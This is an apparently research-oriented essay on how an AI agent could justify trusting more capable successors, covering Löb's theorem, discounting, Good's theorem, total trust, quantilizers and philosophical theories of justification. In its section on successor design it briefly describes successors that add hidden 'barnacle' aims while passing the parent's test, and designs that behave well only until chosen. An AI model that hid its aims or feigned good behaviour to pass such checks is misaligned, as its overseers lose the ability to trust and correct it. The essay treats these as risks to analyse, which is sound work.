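Some people attribute the paradox to the agent's goal. One participant in the discussion of reflective oracles found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many ways of reasoning fail on infinite problems and such problems seem unlikely to arise.

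*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) has examples of endless delay that don't depend on self-trust. In one, an agent has a reservoir of value that doubles at every step but requires a fixed amount of upkeep. If the reservoir starts at 10 units, doubles daily and requires 1 unit of upkeep a day, it will hold 10,240 units after ten days, for 10 units of upkeep in total. Waiting another day is always worth it, so an agent that expects to live for ever keeps maintaining the reservoir and never uses it.

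Another example uses the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and the prize doubles with each head. The average prize is infinite, but any prize the player wins is finite. An agent that maximizes its average prize will therefore give up its winnings and pay a fee to play again whenever it can.

*Discounting*, which gives later payoffs less weight, avoids this kind of delay if the weights shrink fast enough. Suppose that pressing the button turns on a lamp permanently, and that having the lamp on is worth 50 cents today, 25 cents tomorrow, and half as much each day after that. Pressing today earns $1 in total, while pressing tomorrow earns 50 cents, so the agent has a reason to press now.

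Fallenstein and Soares showed that discounting also makes successors easier to trust. Let plan A pay aₜ on day t and plan B pay bₜ, with every payoff between 0 and 1, and let γₜ be the weight on day t, with the weights adding up to a finite total. A is at least as good as B exactly when the following holds for every choice of days S and R:

(sum of γₜaₜ up to day S) + (sum of γₜ after day S) ≥ (sum of γₜbₜ up to day R)

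The left side is what A has earned by day S plus the most it could still earn. If A is worse than B, a computer will eventually find an S and R that show it, provided it can calculate the weights and payoffs. For example, if A leaves the lamp off today and tomorrow, it can earn at most 25 cents after that, while B has already earned 50 cents on its first day by pressing. So "A is at least as good as B" is a claim that a counterexample could refute, and an agent using a theory like Fallenstein's can trust a successor's proof of it. An endless line of agents can then trust one another without having to believe anything false.

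Eisenstat's tiling theorem similarly requires later actions to matter less and less. Fallenstein suggested the same restriction for agents with reflective oracles, hoping to prove that these agents act well.

But some goals without a deadline are reasonable. Another participant in the discussion of reflective oracles asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely, if it lasted long enough. Someone who thinks it couldn't can't accept this restriction, because discounting would make their agent easier to trust by giving it a different goal.

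### The case against the trust

Unlike the reservoir problem, the button problem has a best solution, because pressing the button on day 0 fully achieves the goal. Whenever the agent uses the reservoir, it would have done better to wait another day, so no day is best. One commenter, crediting Soares, argued that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now. A formal agent that doesn't see this fails to capture something about human reasoning.

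The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a human procrastinator who has to write a book review but would rather play the computer game Farmville. If he expects his future self to do the work, he plays now. If he expects his future self to play too, he sees no point in starting, because the review won't get finished. He plays either way, but the more inclined he is to play, the less reason he has to trust his future self to work. The agent with the button, by contrast, can remember on day 1000 a thousand versions that used the same argument and waited, and still be as certain as on day 0 that some version will press it.

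The problem can also arise in a finite world. If the agent reasons as though there will always be another day, it will keep waiting until its hardware fails and never press the button. A deadline helps only if the agent takes it into account.

The better answer is that the error is in the trust, and the goal only reveals it. The 2013 theorem applies to theories whether or not any agent uses them. If each theory in an endless series proves that the next one's theorems are true, every theory in the series has false theorems. An agent that has to press a button acts on a false theorem every day, but one that only wants to prevent collisions may never do so.

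## What can be known about a successor more capable than oneself

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the trust a parent needs in its successor with the example of planning a route through an unfamiliar city. People plan the route before they arrive, but they don't plan each step. They trust their later selves to work out the rest when they can see the street signs. The parent's position is harder, because its successor may be a better reasoner as well as better informed, and the parent has to approve it before it has done anything.

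### Acts, method, value and aims

A parent agent may know something about its successor's goals and actions, how the successor chooses those actions, and how much value they will achieve.

By Vinge's principle, the parent can't list the successor's future acts in advance, but it could run the successor for a while and watch. *Embedded Agency* shows that watching establishes little if the parent can't understand the code. Suppose a program must print 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 a great many times and then print 0. To be certain about a program, the parent would have to watch it for longer than the slowest such program of the same length takes to print its 0. That waiting time grows with the length of the program faster than any function a computer can calculate. It is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which usually measures the longest time that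 a simple machine of a given size can run before it stops. For machines with two symbols and five internal states, the record is 47,176,870 steps. For six states, the number is too large to write out in digits.

A parent can sometimes predict what its successor will do just by reading the code. If the only printing instruction in a program is "print 1", it will never print 0. But when the successor has to pursue a goal, the parent must know its aims as well as its method. Two chess programs could search the same tree of moves equally well, yet one would play to lose if it scored its own defeats highest.

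Even then, the parent may not know how good the results will be, but it doesn't need an exact figure. A passenger can expect a taxi to reach the station in about twenty minutes without knowing which streets the driver will take. If the parent knew the exact value of every situation, it could work out the acts itself. Similarly, a chess player who could tell whether any position is a win with best play would only have to check the thirty or so legal moves and pick one that leads to a winning position.

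The main proposals differ in what they require the parent to know:

| Proposal | Acts | Method | Value | Aims | Vinge's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about every possible act | Unknown | Known from the code | The goal or the null outcome | Same goal as the parent | Respected |
| Reflective oracles | The oracle supplies them | Known from the code | The oracle supplies it | Known from the code | Broken |
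| Logical induction | Later prices unknown | Same algorithm, run for longer | Reliability of beliefs, not payoffs | Not covered | Respected |
| The 2025 theorem for UDT 1.0 | Unknown | Known to be UDT 1.0 | Not underestimated, even with the act unknown | Same payoffs as the parent | Almost broken |

Demski and colleagues themselves gave the last verdict on Faith in Joint Argmax, and the chess example suggests why. The better an agent estimates value across different situations, the less work it has left to do in finding which actions to take.

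Proof is consistent with the principle, but it only shows the parent that a successor meets a minimum standard. A successor that never writes anything in the registers meets it, and so does one that finds 2 and 6 within a second. Logical induction is also consistent with the principle, but a parent that trusts its successor's beliefs still has to find out what the successor will do with them.

### More evidence

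A successor may be more capable because it has better sensors. A proof-based parent can deal with this fairly easily. Suppose the successor adds the sentence "the track is clear" to its theory T whenever its new camera reports a clear track. The parent needs some assurance that the camera is right. The camera's accuracy depends on physical facts about lenses and weather, so the parent can treat it like any other claim about the world, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle requires.

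The camera doesn't require extra trust in mathematics. If the successor proves φ from T and "the track is clear", then T by itself proves "if the track is clear, then φ". A parent that accepts T's proofs can therefore accept φ whenever the camera is right. The Löbian obstacle remains if the parent can't accept T's proofs.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that uses probabilities never lowers its expected payoff by looking at free evidence before making a choice. Suppose the timetable program assigns equal probabilities to the track being clear and blocked. Sending a train earns $100 if the track is clear and loses $200 if it is blocked, and keeping the train in the station earns nothing. Sending the train would lose $50 on average, so the program keeps it in the station. It would send the train only if the probability of a clear track were above two thirds.

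Now let the program check a camera first:

- If the camera is always right, the program sends the train after half the reports and earns $100 each time, for an average of $50.
- If the camera is right 80 per cent of the time, sending the train after a "clear" report is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or $40. Half the reports are "clear", so the average is $20.
- If the camera is right 60 per cent of the time, even a "clear" report leaves the probability below two thirds. The program never sends the train and earns nothing, as before.

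In Good's proof, an act's expected payoff before a report arrives is an average over the possible reports. After each report, the agent picks the best act given that report, so its expected payoff is at least as high as that of the act it would have picked without the report. The agent doesn't need to know what the report will be, so the argument is consistent with Vinge's principle. A parent can use it to approve a successor with better sensors than its own.

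But the parent has to know that the successor will draw the same conclusions from each report as the parent would. If the new sensor measures something the parent has never considered, such as vibrations in the rails, the parent may not know what a reading would mean. The payoffs also must not depend on whether the agent looks at the evidence. This condition fails in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that sees the coin and updates does worse on average than one that has to decide beforehand.

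### More computing time

Good's theorem applies to logically omniscient agents, which have nothing to gain from further thought, so it gives no reason to prefer a faster computer. A real successor with more time to think will change its mind without observing anything new.

In the standard theory, an agent learns by starting with a large collection of hypotheses and ruling some out. According to *Embedded Agency*, agents that learn in other ways tend to conflict with their future selves, so that their actions on Monday partly undo their actions on Tuesday. An updateless agent avoids this conflict by choosing its responses from an earlier point of view, but this gives the hardest work to the earlier version, which has the least computing power. For example, a program that chooses between full and reduced service each morning has two options to compare, but if it must decide in advance how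 to respond to each of thirty possible snow readings, it has more than a billion policies to compare.

The self-trust theorem for logical induction directly addresses a successor that is more capable because it has run the same algorithm for more days. For an agent that relies on proof, more time just means longer proofs in the same theory. If the parent could accept the theory, it could also accept those proofs.

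### Stronger mathematics

A successor may also have axioms that its parent lacks. A parent that relies on proof and uses T can't establish that T is sound, so it can't establish that T+1 is sound either. Yet a theorem of T+1 may be the kind of result the parent wanted a better reasoner for, as Goodstein's theorem would be for a parent that uses Peano arithmetic.

The parent could test the new axioms by comparing their consequences with results it can prove itself, but these tests cover only questions the parent could already answer. An unsound theory might pass all of them and still give wrong answers to questions the parent can't answer itself.

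Some additions are safer because they shorten proofs without yielding new results about numbers. For example, a theory called ACA₀ adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves every statement about numbers alone that ACA₀ proves, although its proof may be vastly longer. Peano arithmetic can also prove that this is so. A parent that uses PA+1, and therefore accepts proofs in Peano arithmetic, can thus accept what a successor proves about numbers in ACA₀. The successor would be faster, but its parent could in principle prove the same results about numbers.

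### When to defer to an expert

Good's theorem and the self-trust theorem both compare an agent with a better-informed version of itself. But a parent agent may want to hand over to a different kind of mind. Philosophers have studied the similar question of when to adopt someone else's opinions.

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule about one's own future opinions. If P is today's probability and P′ is the probability one will have later, then for any claim A:

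P(A, given that P′(A) = r) = r

Under van Fraassen's rule, someone who learns that they will be 70 per cent confident of rain tomorrow morning should be 70 per cent confident now. This is sensible if the change in opinion comes from learning, but opinions also change for other reasons. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it shouldn't become confident now. William Talbott's example was a diner who is certain tonight that dinner is spaghetti. A year from now, the diner will remember only that spaghetti was a common dinner, and will give a low probability to having eaten it tonight. That is no reason to be less certain now. A reasoner designing its successor therefore can't use the rule to find out whether a change is an improvement, because it has to know this before it can apply the rule.

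*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that the rule also fails for some experts who deserve trust. These experts are *modest*, meaning they are not certain what their own probabilities are, or whether theirs are the ones to defer to. Suppose a successor gives "clear" a probability of 90 per cent when the track is clear, and gives "blocked" a probability of 80 per cent when it is blocked. The successor can't know its own probabilities exactly, because it could then deduce the state of the track from them. The parent starts at 50 per cent and knows how the successor's opinions depend on the track.

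Under van Fraassen's rule, if the parent learns that this successor is 90 per cent confident of a clear track, the parent should be 90 per cent confident too. But the successor is 90 per cent confident only when the track is clear, so the parent should be certain. The parent therefore breaks the rule even though the successor is plainly better informed.

Under a popular amendment, the parent adopts the opinions the expert would have if it learned what its own opinions were. That works here, since the successor would then be certain too. But a successor that gives the truth a probability of only 20 per cent in both cases could also deduce the truth from its own opinions, so the amended rule approves it, even though anyone who let it bet on the track would lose every time.

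### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues proposed that deferring to an expert means being willing to let the expert make any decision on one's behalf. They showed that this holds exactly when a condition they call *total trust* does. Let E be the parent's estimate of a quantity and E′ the successor's. For every quantity X and every number t:

E(X, given that E′(X) is at least t) ≥ t

If the parent learns that its successor values an act at $20 or more, the parent should value it at $20 or more too, though their exact values may differ.

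We can check the condition for the modest successor. Let X be the payoff from sending the train. If the track is clear, the successor's estimate of X is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or $70. If the track is blocked, its estimate is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 200, or −$140.

- If t is −140 or less, the successor's estimate is at least t in both cases, so the parent learns nothing. Its own estimate is −$50, which is above t.
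- If t is above −140 and no more than 70, the successor's estimate reaches t only when the track is clear. The parent then expects $100, which is also above t.
- If t is above 70, the successor's estimate never reaches it, and there is nothing to check.

The same is true of every other quantity, because the successor is closer to the truth than the parent whether the track is clear or blocked. The parent expects $50 if it lets the successor decide, since the successor sends the train only when the track is clear, and $0 if it decides for itself. If a blocked track cost $1000 instead of $200, the successor would be too cautious to send the train, but delegating would still leave the parent no worse off.

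Part of the proof shows why no condition weaker than total trust is enough for the parent to hand over every decision. Suppose total trust fails for some act because the parent expects only $15 from it in the cases where the successor's estimate is at least $20. If the choice is between the act and a sure payment very slightly below $20, the successor will choose the act in exactly those cases, but the parent would prefer the sure payment. So the parent would not hand over this decision.

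The condition has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. In *Evidence*, which linked deference to Good's theorem, Dorst had used a principle about probabilities. If the expert is at least 70 per cent confident of something, the person deferring should be too, and likewise for every other percentage. Dorst and colleagues found a case that satisfies even the conditional form of this principle, but in which the person deferring still expects to lose money. A bet pays $29 in one possible world, loses $3 in a second and loses $13 in a third. The expert estimates the bet's value at $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60, depending on the world, and so always accepts. The person deferring gives the three worlds probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent, and so expects to lose 26 cents by letting the expert decide.

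The self-trust theorem for logical induction has the same form as the principle about probabilities, except that its threshold is gradual and its error shrinks. A related theorem in the 2016 paper covers bounded quantities. A logical inductor therefore comes close, in the long run, to totally trusting its later self. Nobody has shown that a parent with limited computing power could establish the same about a successor of a different design. Total trust assumes a finite list of possibilities and a parent that obeys the laws of probability exactly.

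### Where the comparison with experts breaks down

Dorst and colleagues have the expert supply the probabilities while the person deferring supplies the payoffs. A successor, however, acts on its own payoffs, so a parent could totally trust its successor's beliefs and still be wrong to build it. Similarly, a patient might have every reason to trust a poisoner's opinions about chemistry, but that trust would not justify letting the poisoner mix the medicine.

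A successor might have other aims besides the parent's goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called such additions "barnacles". In the register example, a successor might set the registers to 2 and 6 and also try to keep the lights on in the machine room. It would pass the parent's test, which covers only whether its acts lead to the goal or to the null outcome. Its own successor might add another aim in the same way. After many generations, the successors could still set registers correctly while spending most of their effort on other things. A parent that maximises its payoff would reject any barnacle that reduced that payoff, but would not object to one that did not seem to reduce it.

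The successor may also think in terms that the parent doesn't have, whereas total trust assumes that both describe the world with the same list of possibilities. *Embedded Agency* compares the successor to someone trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's goals may make no sense in the helper's understanding of the world, and the helper may be able to make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. Suppose the parent's goal on the railway is that no two trains ever occupy the same section of track, and the successor invents a signalling system that replaces sections with a moving safety zone around each train. The successor would have to work out what the parent would have wanted, which the parent could not have told it in advance.

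People usually consult experts they did not make, whereas a parent agent chooses its successor's design. If it searches many designs for the one that looks best, it will tend to pick one that exploits mistakes in its own judgement. Careful use of probability helps if the parent's initial beliefs allow for such mistakes. But *Embedded Agency* expresses doubt that any set of beliefs can anticipate the faults of designs selected because they look good according to those beliefs. If the designs are varied enough, some may even be agents that behave well only until the parent has chosen them.

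One remedy is to search less hard. A *quantilizer* takes a collection of designs it has reason to trust and picks at random from, say, the 1 per cent it rates highest, instead of taking the top one. If the parent overestimates the designs in the collection by at most some amount on average, then it overestimates that 1 per cent by at most 100 times as much on average, even if all of the error falls on them. There is no comparable limit for the single top-rated design. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer, so a parent that chose its successor this cautiously might get one that chooses the next less cautiously.

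## The regress of justification and the main answers to it

A parent uses its own judgement to examine a successor's design, and any check on that judgement has to use it again. Philosophers have known a version of this difficulty since antiquity, when Sextus Empiricus recorded it among the arguments of the Greek sceptics. Applied to methods of reasoning, the argument is:

1. Nobody is justified in relying on a method of reasoning without support for it, meaning a good reason to think that it leads to the truth.
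2. The support comes from the method itself, from another method, or from nothing.
3. Support from the method itself is worthless, since people could defend a bad method in the same way.
4. Support from another method is only as good as that method, which needs support in turn. The chain of methods goes on for ever, returns to a method already in it, or stops at one with no support.
5. An endless chain supports nothing, because each method only passes on support that has to come from the next.
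6. So nobody is justified in relying on any method.

The timetable program, for example, assumes that the future will resemble the past. It predicts that snow will delay tomorrow's trains because snow always has. Its evidence for reasoning this way is that doing so has worked so far, but past success is a reason to expect more success only if the future resembles the past.

### What the Tortoise wouldn't grant

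Deductive logic might seem to escape if we state its rules openly and add them to our premises. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed why this fails. The Tortoise picks a short argument from Euclid's geometry and has Achilles write it in his notebook:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
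- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts the premises A and B but doesn't see why it must accept the conclusion Z. Achilles therefore asks it to grant C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles needs D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and then E. Some months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps in his notebook, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

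*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), an introduction to Carroll's dialogue, reports that nobody published a response to the dialogue in his lifetime, though it is now a classic. The usual moral is that a rule of inference is something one follows, and no number of premises can replace following it. A computer that stores a million sentences of the form "if A, then B" will derive nothing from them unless it also has code that takes A and "if A, then B" and outputs B.

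Adding a soundness schema to a theory resembles adding C. Suppose someone doubts whether the theorems of T are true, and we add the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ. To derive φ from the new axiom, the doubter has to rely on a proof in the enlarged theory, whose soundness is now in question. Adding a soundness schema for that theory produces another theory whose soundness can be questioned, and so on.

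Carroll's added premises are unnecessary, since Z already follows from A and B. Adding a soundness schema for T, however, yields new theorems, including the consistency of T. Repeatedly adding such schemas therefore achieves something, even though none of them gives the doubter what they asked for.

### Foundations and mutual support

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs and methods need no support from anything else. Someone with a headache doesn't need evidence that they have one, and it's hard to see what evidence could add. Likewise, someone who accepts A and "if A, then B" but wants a further reason to accept B may not understand the word "if".

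Laurence BonJour objected in 1985 that a foundational belief must have some feature that makes it worth trusting, such as being obvious. If we have reason to think that obvious beliefs tend to be true, then they depend on that reason and are not foundations. If we have no such reason, relying on them looks arbitrary. Beliefs that seem obvious are also sometimes false. It once seemed obvious that every property determines a set of the things that have it, but Bertrand Russell found in 1901 that this leads to a contradiction. And the safest foundations, such as elementary logic or the belief that one has a headache, tell us very little about things like whether a train will run tomorrow.

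Coherentists think that beliefs can support one another without any of them being more basic than the rest. Similarly, two unreliable witnesses can together provide good evidence. Suppose a train is on one of ten tracks, each equally likely, and two witnesses who have never spoken to each other both name track 7. Each witness is right only 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise names one of the nine wrong tracks at random. If the train is on track 7, the chance that both name it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If it's on another track, the chance that both name track 7 is about 0.44 per cent. Their agreement therefore raises the probability that the train is on track 7 from 10 per cent to 80 per cent.

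But if both witnesses had named tracks at random, their agreement would have left the probability at 10 per cent. Agreement can increase credibility only if there is some already. Well-plotted novels are coherent too, even when they contradict each other. The coherentist therefore needs some reason to think that our beliefs are connected to the world to begin with.

### Reliability without knowledge of it

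Reliabilists reject the first premise's demand for support. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable. This explains how small children can know there is a dog in the room without having any view about whether eyesight is reliable.

William Alston considered in 1986 how someone might try to show that eyesight is reliable. They could list occasions on which a signal looked red and was red, and infer that their eyesight is usually accurate. This isn't ordinary circular reasoning, because the conclusion isn't among the premises. But the only evidence that the signals were red came from looking at them. Alston called this *epistemic circularity* and argued that it need not make the argument useless. If eyesight is in fact reliable, the premises are justified, so the conclusion can be too. However, a crystal-gazer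 can compile the same sort of record for crystal balls, and neither argument shows which source is reliable.

Jonathan Vogel sharpened the objection in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, a driver who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it was right this time. After many such readings, she has counted no errors and infers that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge is in fact reliable, every step seems to be justified under reliabilism, even though she has never independently checked the gauge. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before one knows that it is reliable, but requiring one to know first that the source is reliable would bring back the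 regress.

One reply is that Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against the gauge, and that a test can support a source only if the source could fail it. This seems right, and it also rules out some tests a machine might run on itself. For example, a program that checked its proofs by asking whether it accepted their conclusions would always pass. But Alston's difficulty remains, because someone still has to judge the result of a proper test.

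### Entitlement and self-trust

In 2004 Crispin Wright proposed that people are entitled to trust some things without evidence for them. Every enquiry has presuppositions, and anyone who doubted them would also have to doubt that the enquiry was worth pursuing. Wright held that we are entitled to trust a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on other presuppositions that are no more secure. This explains how a scientist can learn from a thermometer without first proving that she isn't dreaming.

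The main worry is that this makes trust sensible without making the presupposition any more likely to be true. Someone escaping a fire may sensibly trust a rope bridge because it is the only way out, but the lack of another route is no evidence that the bridge will hold. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) likewise notes that philosophers generally treat entitlement as weaker than justification.

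In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Richard Foley gave up on guarantees. He argued that nobody can defend their most basic faculties without using them, and that rationality should not depend on doing so. All enquiry involves some trust in oneself. We can reasonably ask that our opinions stand up to our own most careful criticism, and evidence of past mistakes should reduce our trust. Foley also thought that this trust extends, up to a point, to other people and to our own past and future opinions, since they come from much the same faculties. The parent wanted to make a close variant of this argument about its successor.

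A careful reasoner with thoroughly bad standards might satisfy Foley's conditions. Foley accepted this because he didn't think being rational guarantees being mostly right.

### Examining one's reasoning with all of it

Yudkowsky gave a related answer in 2008, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He first conceded that the rules of probability don't settle the matter. Suppose we draw nine balls from an urn without putting them back, and three are red and six are white. If we assumed at the start that every proportion of red was equally likely, the next ball has a 4/11 chance of being red. If we assumed that the urn held ten balls of each colour, the chance is 7/11. The same draws support opposite predictions because the starting assumptions differ.

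Yudkowsky proposes treating "should I trust my brain?" like any other hard question, by looking at how well the brain has done on various problems and where it came from. Natural selection gives specific grounds for doubt, since it fitted the brain for life on the savannah rather than for mathematics. It also explains why brains work at all, since animals that expected the opposite of what had always happened would have died out. One has to use one's present brain for this examination, because there is no alternative. If a principle does badly, one changes it and looks again with the improved set of principles.

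Yudkowsky differs from a foundationalist in holding that no assumption is exempt from questioning. He thinks nobody can meet the demand for a justification that starts from nothing, because "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock". Argument may not help a listener who doesn't already infer B from A and "if A, then B", as Achilles finds with the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue.

An obvious objection is that this permits circular reasoning. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" and "the mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". The first sentence implies that both are true, but there is no plausible explanation of how the writing could have come to match the facts about helium. Eyes and brains differ from the sheet because their evolution in a world with regularities plausibly explains how they could have come to match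 the facts.

This is a real difference, but our knowledge of evolution comes from the methods in question, so the argument is still epistemically circular in Alston's sense. It is better than Roxanne's argument because the examination can reveal faults. Yudkowsky offered no exact test for telling good loops from bad ones, relying instead on common sense. He also admitted that most minds that had merely reached agreement with themselves would be wrong.

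### What accepting a theory commits one to

Logicians have a more precise version of the dispute. Someone who accepts Peano arithmetic can't derive its soundness schema from it, but it would be odd to accept the axioms and doubt that the theorems are true. The *implicit commitment thesis*, which Walter Dean named and criticised, is that accepting a theory commits one to statements that the theory doesn't prove, such as its consistency.

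Brauer defended a version for theories whose axioms leave no room for mathematical doubt. His example is Robinson arithmetic, which has a few simple axioms for addition and multiplication and no principle of induction. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms of T but has a mathematical reason to doubt "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Then there is a plausible case in which T proves φ and φ is false.
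3. In that case one of T's axioms is false too, because φ follows from them.
4. But the person is certain of the axioms, so there is no such case.

The argument is about a person's reasons and isn't a proof in T, so it doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. It covers the schema only one sentence at a time. Brauer took no position on the general form, which begins "for every x" and is what the parent in the register example needs.

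Dean objects that some people have a coherent reason to accept a theory and nothing stronger. Finitists, as William Tait described them, accept each particular function that one can build by simple repetition, but have no general concept of a function. They can therefore accept every axiom of their theory without being able to consider the theory as a whole. Daniel Isaacson held that Peano arithmetic contains exactly what we can see to be true from our grasp of the whole numbers, and that seeing that it is consistent also requires the concept of a proof.

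Brauer replied that the thesis applies only to those who accept a theory under a description they recognise and who have the general concept of proof. On this account, the finitist does not meet the first condition. The parent in the register example meets both, because it can read its own axioms and is already reasoning about its successor's proofs.

Others have proposed a weaker commitment. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*, argue that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed core of principles about truth, and that any further commitment depends on why they accept it. Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, explains that for suitable theories this core proves nothing new in the theory's own language. Dean's cases are then no longer counterexamples, but the core also can't provide the new conclusions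 about numbers that a parent agent needs.

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, instead used Wright's idea to argue that consistency is a presupposition of working in a theory, so someone who accepts the theory can be warranted in believing that it is consistent without having justified that belief. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, replied that he wouldn't accept this in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam. He also pointed out that adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces a consistent theory that disproves its own consistency. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) describes a test that excludes such theories by requiring a theory to be consistent with its own soundness, though not to prove it.

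Halbach's main objection is that a reasonable theory may commit its user to far too much. He started with Peano arithmetic and added a concept of truth with natural rules, such as the rule that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. He then added the claim that everything this theory proves is true, then the same claim about the enlarged theory, and so on. The original theory and every finite extension of it prove only true statements about numbers. But all the finite stages together are ω-inconsistent, like the theories in infinite descent, and the next stage is outright inconsistent. If accepting a theory committed someone to all these additions, anyone who accepted the first theory would be committed to everything.

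Halbach granted that one could call the starting theory unreasonable, and that the objection needs more examples. But he suspected that "implicit commitment is a delusion". On his account, people quickly add a concept of truth, use it to put together an informal soundness proof, and then forget that they added anything. This account is plausible, and if it is right, the parent still has to justify what it added.

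### How far the ladder goes

If it is legitimate to extend a theory by adding a claim that it is reliable, repeating this step might yield every truth about numbers. In 1939 Alan Turing studied sequences of theories in which each adds a claim about the reliability of those before it, continuing through the infinite ordinals. Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that if each step adds the general form of the soundness schema, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some point in some such sequence starting from Peano arithmetic.

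This result falls short of a complete success for self-trust because, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Feferman's proof relies on non-standard ways of describing the theories' axioms. So does an earlier and simpler proof of Turing's. In Turing's version, let φ be a claim that one counterexample would refute, such as "no two trains will ever meet". We describe a sequence of theories so that, if φ were false, one of them would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. The next theory has the axiom that this one is consistent, and can therefore prove φ. But to know that the description picks out a genuine ladder of theories, we must already know that φ is true.

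The sequence therefore proves a truth that its designer built into it. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) adds that some single paths up the ladder lead to every arithmetical truth, but identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Feferman himself emphasised that the result has limited significance for what anyone can know.

### Stepping beyond any limit one can see

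In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, made public in 2005, Weaver challenged the idea that a rational reasoner could have a fixed limit of this kind. If we can show that an agent would accept every statement in some collection, the agent should be able to see this too. It could then go beyond the collection, for example by asserting that the collection is consistent. So the collection can't have been everything the agent would accept.

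Weaver disputed a well-known claim about predicativists, who hold that mathematicians must build sets up from below, using only what they have already defined. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had concluded that predicativists can establish every ordinal below one called Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself. A sequence of smaller ordinals γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … leads up to Γ₀, and essentially the same argument takes the reasoner from each to the next. Weaver asked why someone who understands mathematical induction couldn't conclude that the argument always works, and so reach Γ₀. *Predicative well-ordering* (2018) objects that the reasoner would always be able to take the next step, yet would have to be surprised each time to find they could.

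One defence was that the reasoner can draw the inference in each case but can't understand the general principle. Weaver replied with a parody in which someone infers B from A and "if A, then B" in each case, but rejects the general rule as meaningless. Carroll's dialogue supports the defence a little, since it shows that people can follow a rule without having it as a premise. But it doesn't explain why a reasoner would reject the general rule after thinking about it.

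Weaver's conclusion about Γ₀ contradicted the accepted view. In *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009) he reported that he had seen no substantive counterargument, and *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) calls the standard analysis "utter nonsense". A lack of replies doesn't show that others agree with him, and the general argument doesn't depend on who is right about predicativists.

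Weaver allowed for exceptions. An agent might be unable to grasp the collection as a whole, like Tait's finitist, or its language might be unable to express consistency. Or it might see that it would accept a proof of each statement but be unable to accept them all on that basis. He found it hard to imagine plausible beliefs that would leave anyone in this last position, but an agent that acts only on proofs in T is in it. The agent can establish which sentences T proves, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding in general that they are true.

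Brauer derived a similar limit for people. Nobody can be mathematically certain that a machine-checkable list of axioms yields all and only the statements they are certain of. If they were, they could also be certain that the list is consistent, which the list doesn't prove. This limit is not much of a problem for people, since nobody has a complete list of what they would accept. The timetable program may well have such a list because it can read its own code, but then it can't be certain that the list is sound.

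## Whether a tiling theorem would answer the regress

The theorem researchers hope for would show that a reasoner with limited computing time can approve successors more capable than itself, that those successors can approve their own, and so on indefinitely. None of them would have to believe anything false, and nobody would have to assume beforehand that they choose well. No existing theorem shows all of this. Even if one did, a sceptic could still ask what it justified, since proving or relying on the theorem requires reasoning.

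The answer depends on which of four claims the theorem supports:

- *Keeping*: the reasoner goes on using its method when it could change it.
- *Endorsement*: the reasoner can approve of its method without contradicting itself.
- *Reliability*: the method mostly leads to true beliefs and good choices.
- *Entitlement*: the reasoner had a right to use the method in the first place.

Some of these can hold without the others. A pocket calculator is reliable but endorses nothing. An astrologer who casts a horoscope to find out whether astrology works, and gets a favourable answer, might keep and endorse an unreliable method. An agent that acts on proofs in ZFC may never prove anything false, yet by Löb's theorem it cannot endorse its method in full. A student with a respected textbook is entitled to trust it even if the book is wrong.

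### Why endorsement might count

People seem to believe that their beliefs are probably true. According to *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, this is why a person would not modify themselves to stop acting on their beliefs. The post is about how to express the same self-trust for an AI that has a complete description of its environment, including itself, and only needs to work out mathematical facts.

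Suppose the timetable program lacks such trust and concludes, by its usual methods, that those methods are mostly wrong. Either the conclusion is true, or the methods have failed on this question. In both cases, the program has a reason to doubt its other conclusions. A tiling theorem would remove one reason for doubt by showing that the program would never conclude that it should replace its own methods.

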